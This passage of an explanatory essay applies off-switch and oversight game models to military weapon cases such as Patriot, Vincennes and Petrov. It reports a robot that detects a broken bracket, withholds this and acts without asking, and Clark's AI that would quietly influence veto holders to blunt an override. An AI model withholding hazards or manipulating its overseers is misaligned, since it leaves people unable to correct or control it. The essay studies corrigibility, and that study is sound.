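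Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human knows only whether hers is version 1 or version 2. If she also knows whether version 1 is 1.0 or 1.1, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant runs one of its two types of code without asking.

Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues describe an AI that may be in one of three situations, one much more common than the others. If it cannot send messages, it always waits. If it can send one of two messages, it can tell the human which of the rare situations it is in, and act without asking in the common one. With three messages, it can report any of the three situations and always wait again. With the payoffs in the published example, the plan to act alone in the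 common situation only ties with a plan that always waits, but a small increase in one payoff breaks the tie, so the conclusion holds.

### Deference by design

An engineer could avoid these incentives by building a machine that waits for the human regardless of the expected payoff. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) does this by giving more weight to waiting than to truthfulness, caution and usefulness combined. He proves that such a machine always waits in the partially observable game, but also that waiting does not by itself make the outcome good, because the human may approve something harmful. To show that people benefit on average, he has to assume a vigilant human, who switches the machine off whenever her information suggests that its action would be worse than doing nothing.

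Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how a sensible human can fail to stop a harmful action. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf, which is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse. The supervisor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of collapse, so the average value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would approve. She would stop the robot only if the chance of collapse were above 430 / (430 + 840), or 34 per cent. This is the firing threshold in reverse, the probability of harm above which stopping is better.

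The robot's sensors have detected a broken bracket. But asking carries a penalty, and the robot expects her to approve anyway, so it goes ahead and the shelf collapses. If both had understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would have known from the question to stop it. In Tong's model she can also learn from repeated accidents, but each accident does damage.

This model builds on *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), in which an AI repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human cannot override the AI unless it asks. In an experiment with simulated software tools, two language models playing the AI and the human learned to ask and oversee, respectively, mainly at risky steps. Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, if acting alone more often benefits the AI, it does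 not leave the human worse off.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an AI that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. Such an AI has a reason to make an override less likely. It could do so without hurting anyone, for instance by influencing the few people who hold the veto, so that the veto remains in place but is no longer an effective check on the AI.

### How far the games fit the military cases

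Patriot's designers built the two modes and its commanders selected one, so the commander, rather than the system, is in the position of the robot in the off-switch game. For the battery with 110 warnings, each missile shot down counts as +1 and each aircraft shot down as −1. Automatic mode, which corresponds to acting, is worth 90 − 20 = 70. Keeping the launchers on standby is worth 0. Semi-automatic mode, which corresponds to waiting, is worth 81 − 2 = 79 if the crew can call the air traffic centre in time, but 70 if they have only a second console with the same software.

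A crew that approves everything also brings the value back to 70, less whatever is lost through the delay. The games mostly assume a rational human, and the evidence that people over-rely on machines is a good reason to doubt this. In semi-automatic mode, as with Nayebi's assistant, the machine always waits, but the benefit depends on the person. The request for approval also carries little information, since the system makes one for every target it proposes to engage, unlike a robot that asks only when it has found a hazard.

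The commander's choice is cruder than the robot's because the robot can consider each action separately, whereas a Patriot mode applied to every track with the same label. The off-switch game also assumes that the human's answer takes no time, but a battery under missile attack loses time waiting for it.

In the original game, the uncertainty is about what the human wants. In the military cases, everyone knew that shooting down a friendly aircraft or an airliner was bad, and the uncertainty was about what the object was, so the partially observable game fits them better. The crew that fired on the Tornado had almost no relevant information that the computer lacked, and in that situation the human's approval adds nothing. Waiting for Petrov's judgment could help because he knew how the software worked and what kind of attack to expect, and neither fact was in the satellite data. But he controlled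 no weapon, so his role was closer to that of the air traffic centre on the telephone than to that of the human with the off switch.

The Vincennes case fits only if a person takes the machine's place, because the air-warfare adviser, not Aegis, proposed firing. Rogers could refuse. At 20 miles he had some evidence of his own, the absence of radar emissions, which changed his decision. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" was more like Tong's robot, because he had noticed the aircraft climbing but did not tell Rogers why he doubted it was a fighter.

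The games also assume that both players know the rules, so the human knows that the robot will do nothing until she answers. If Hawley's account is right, the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown believed that the battery would wait for an answer too, but it was already set to fire.
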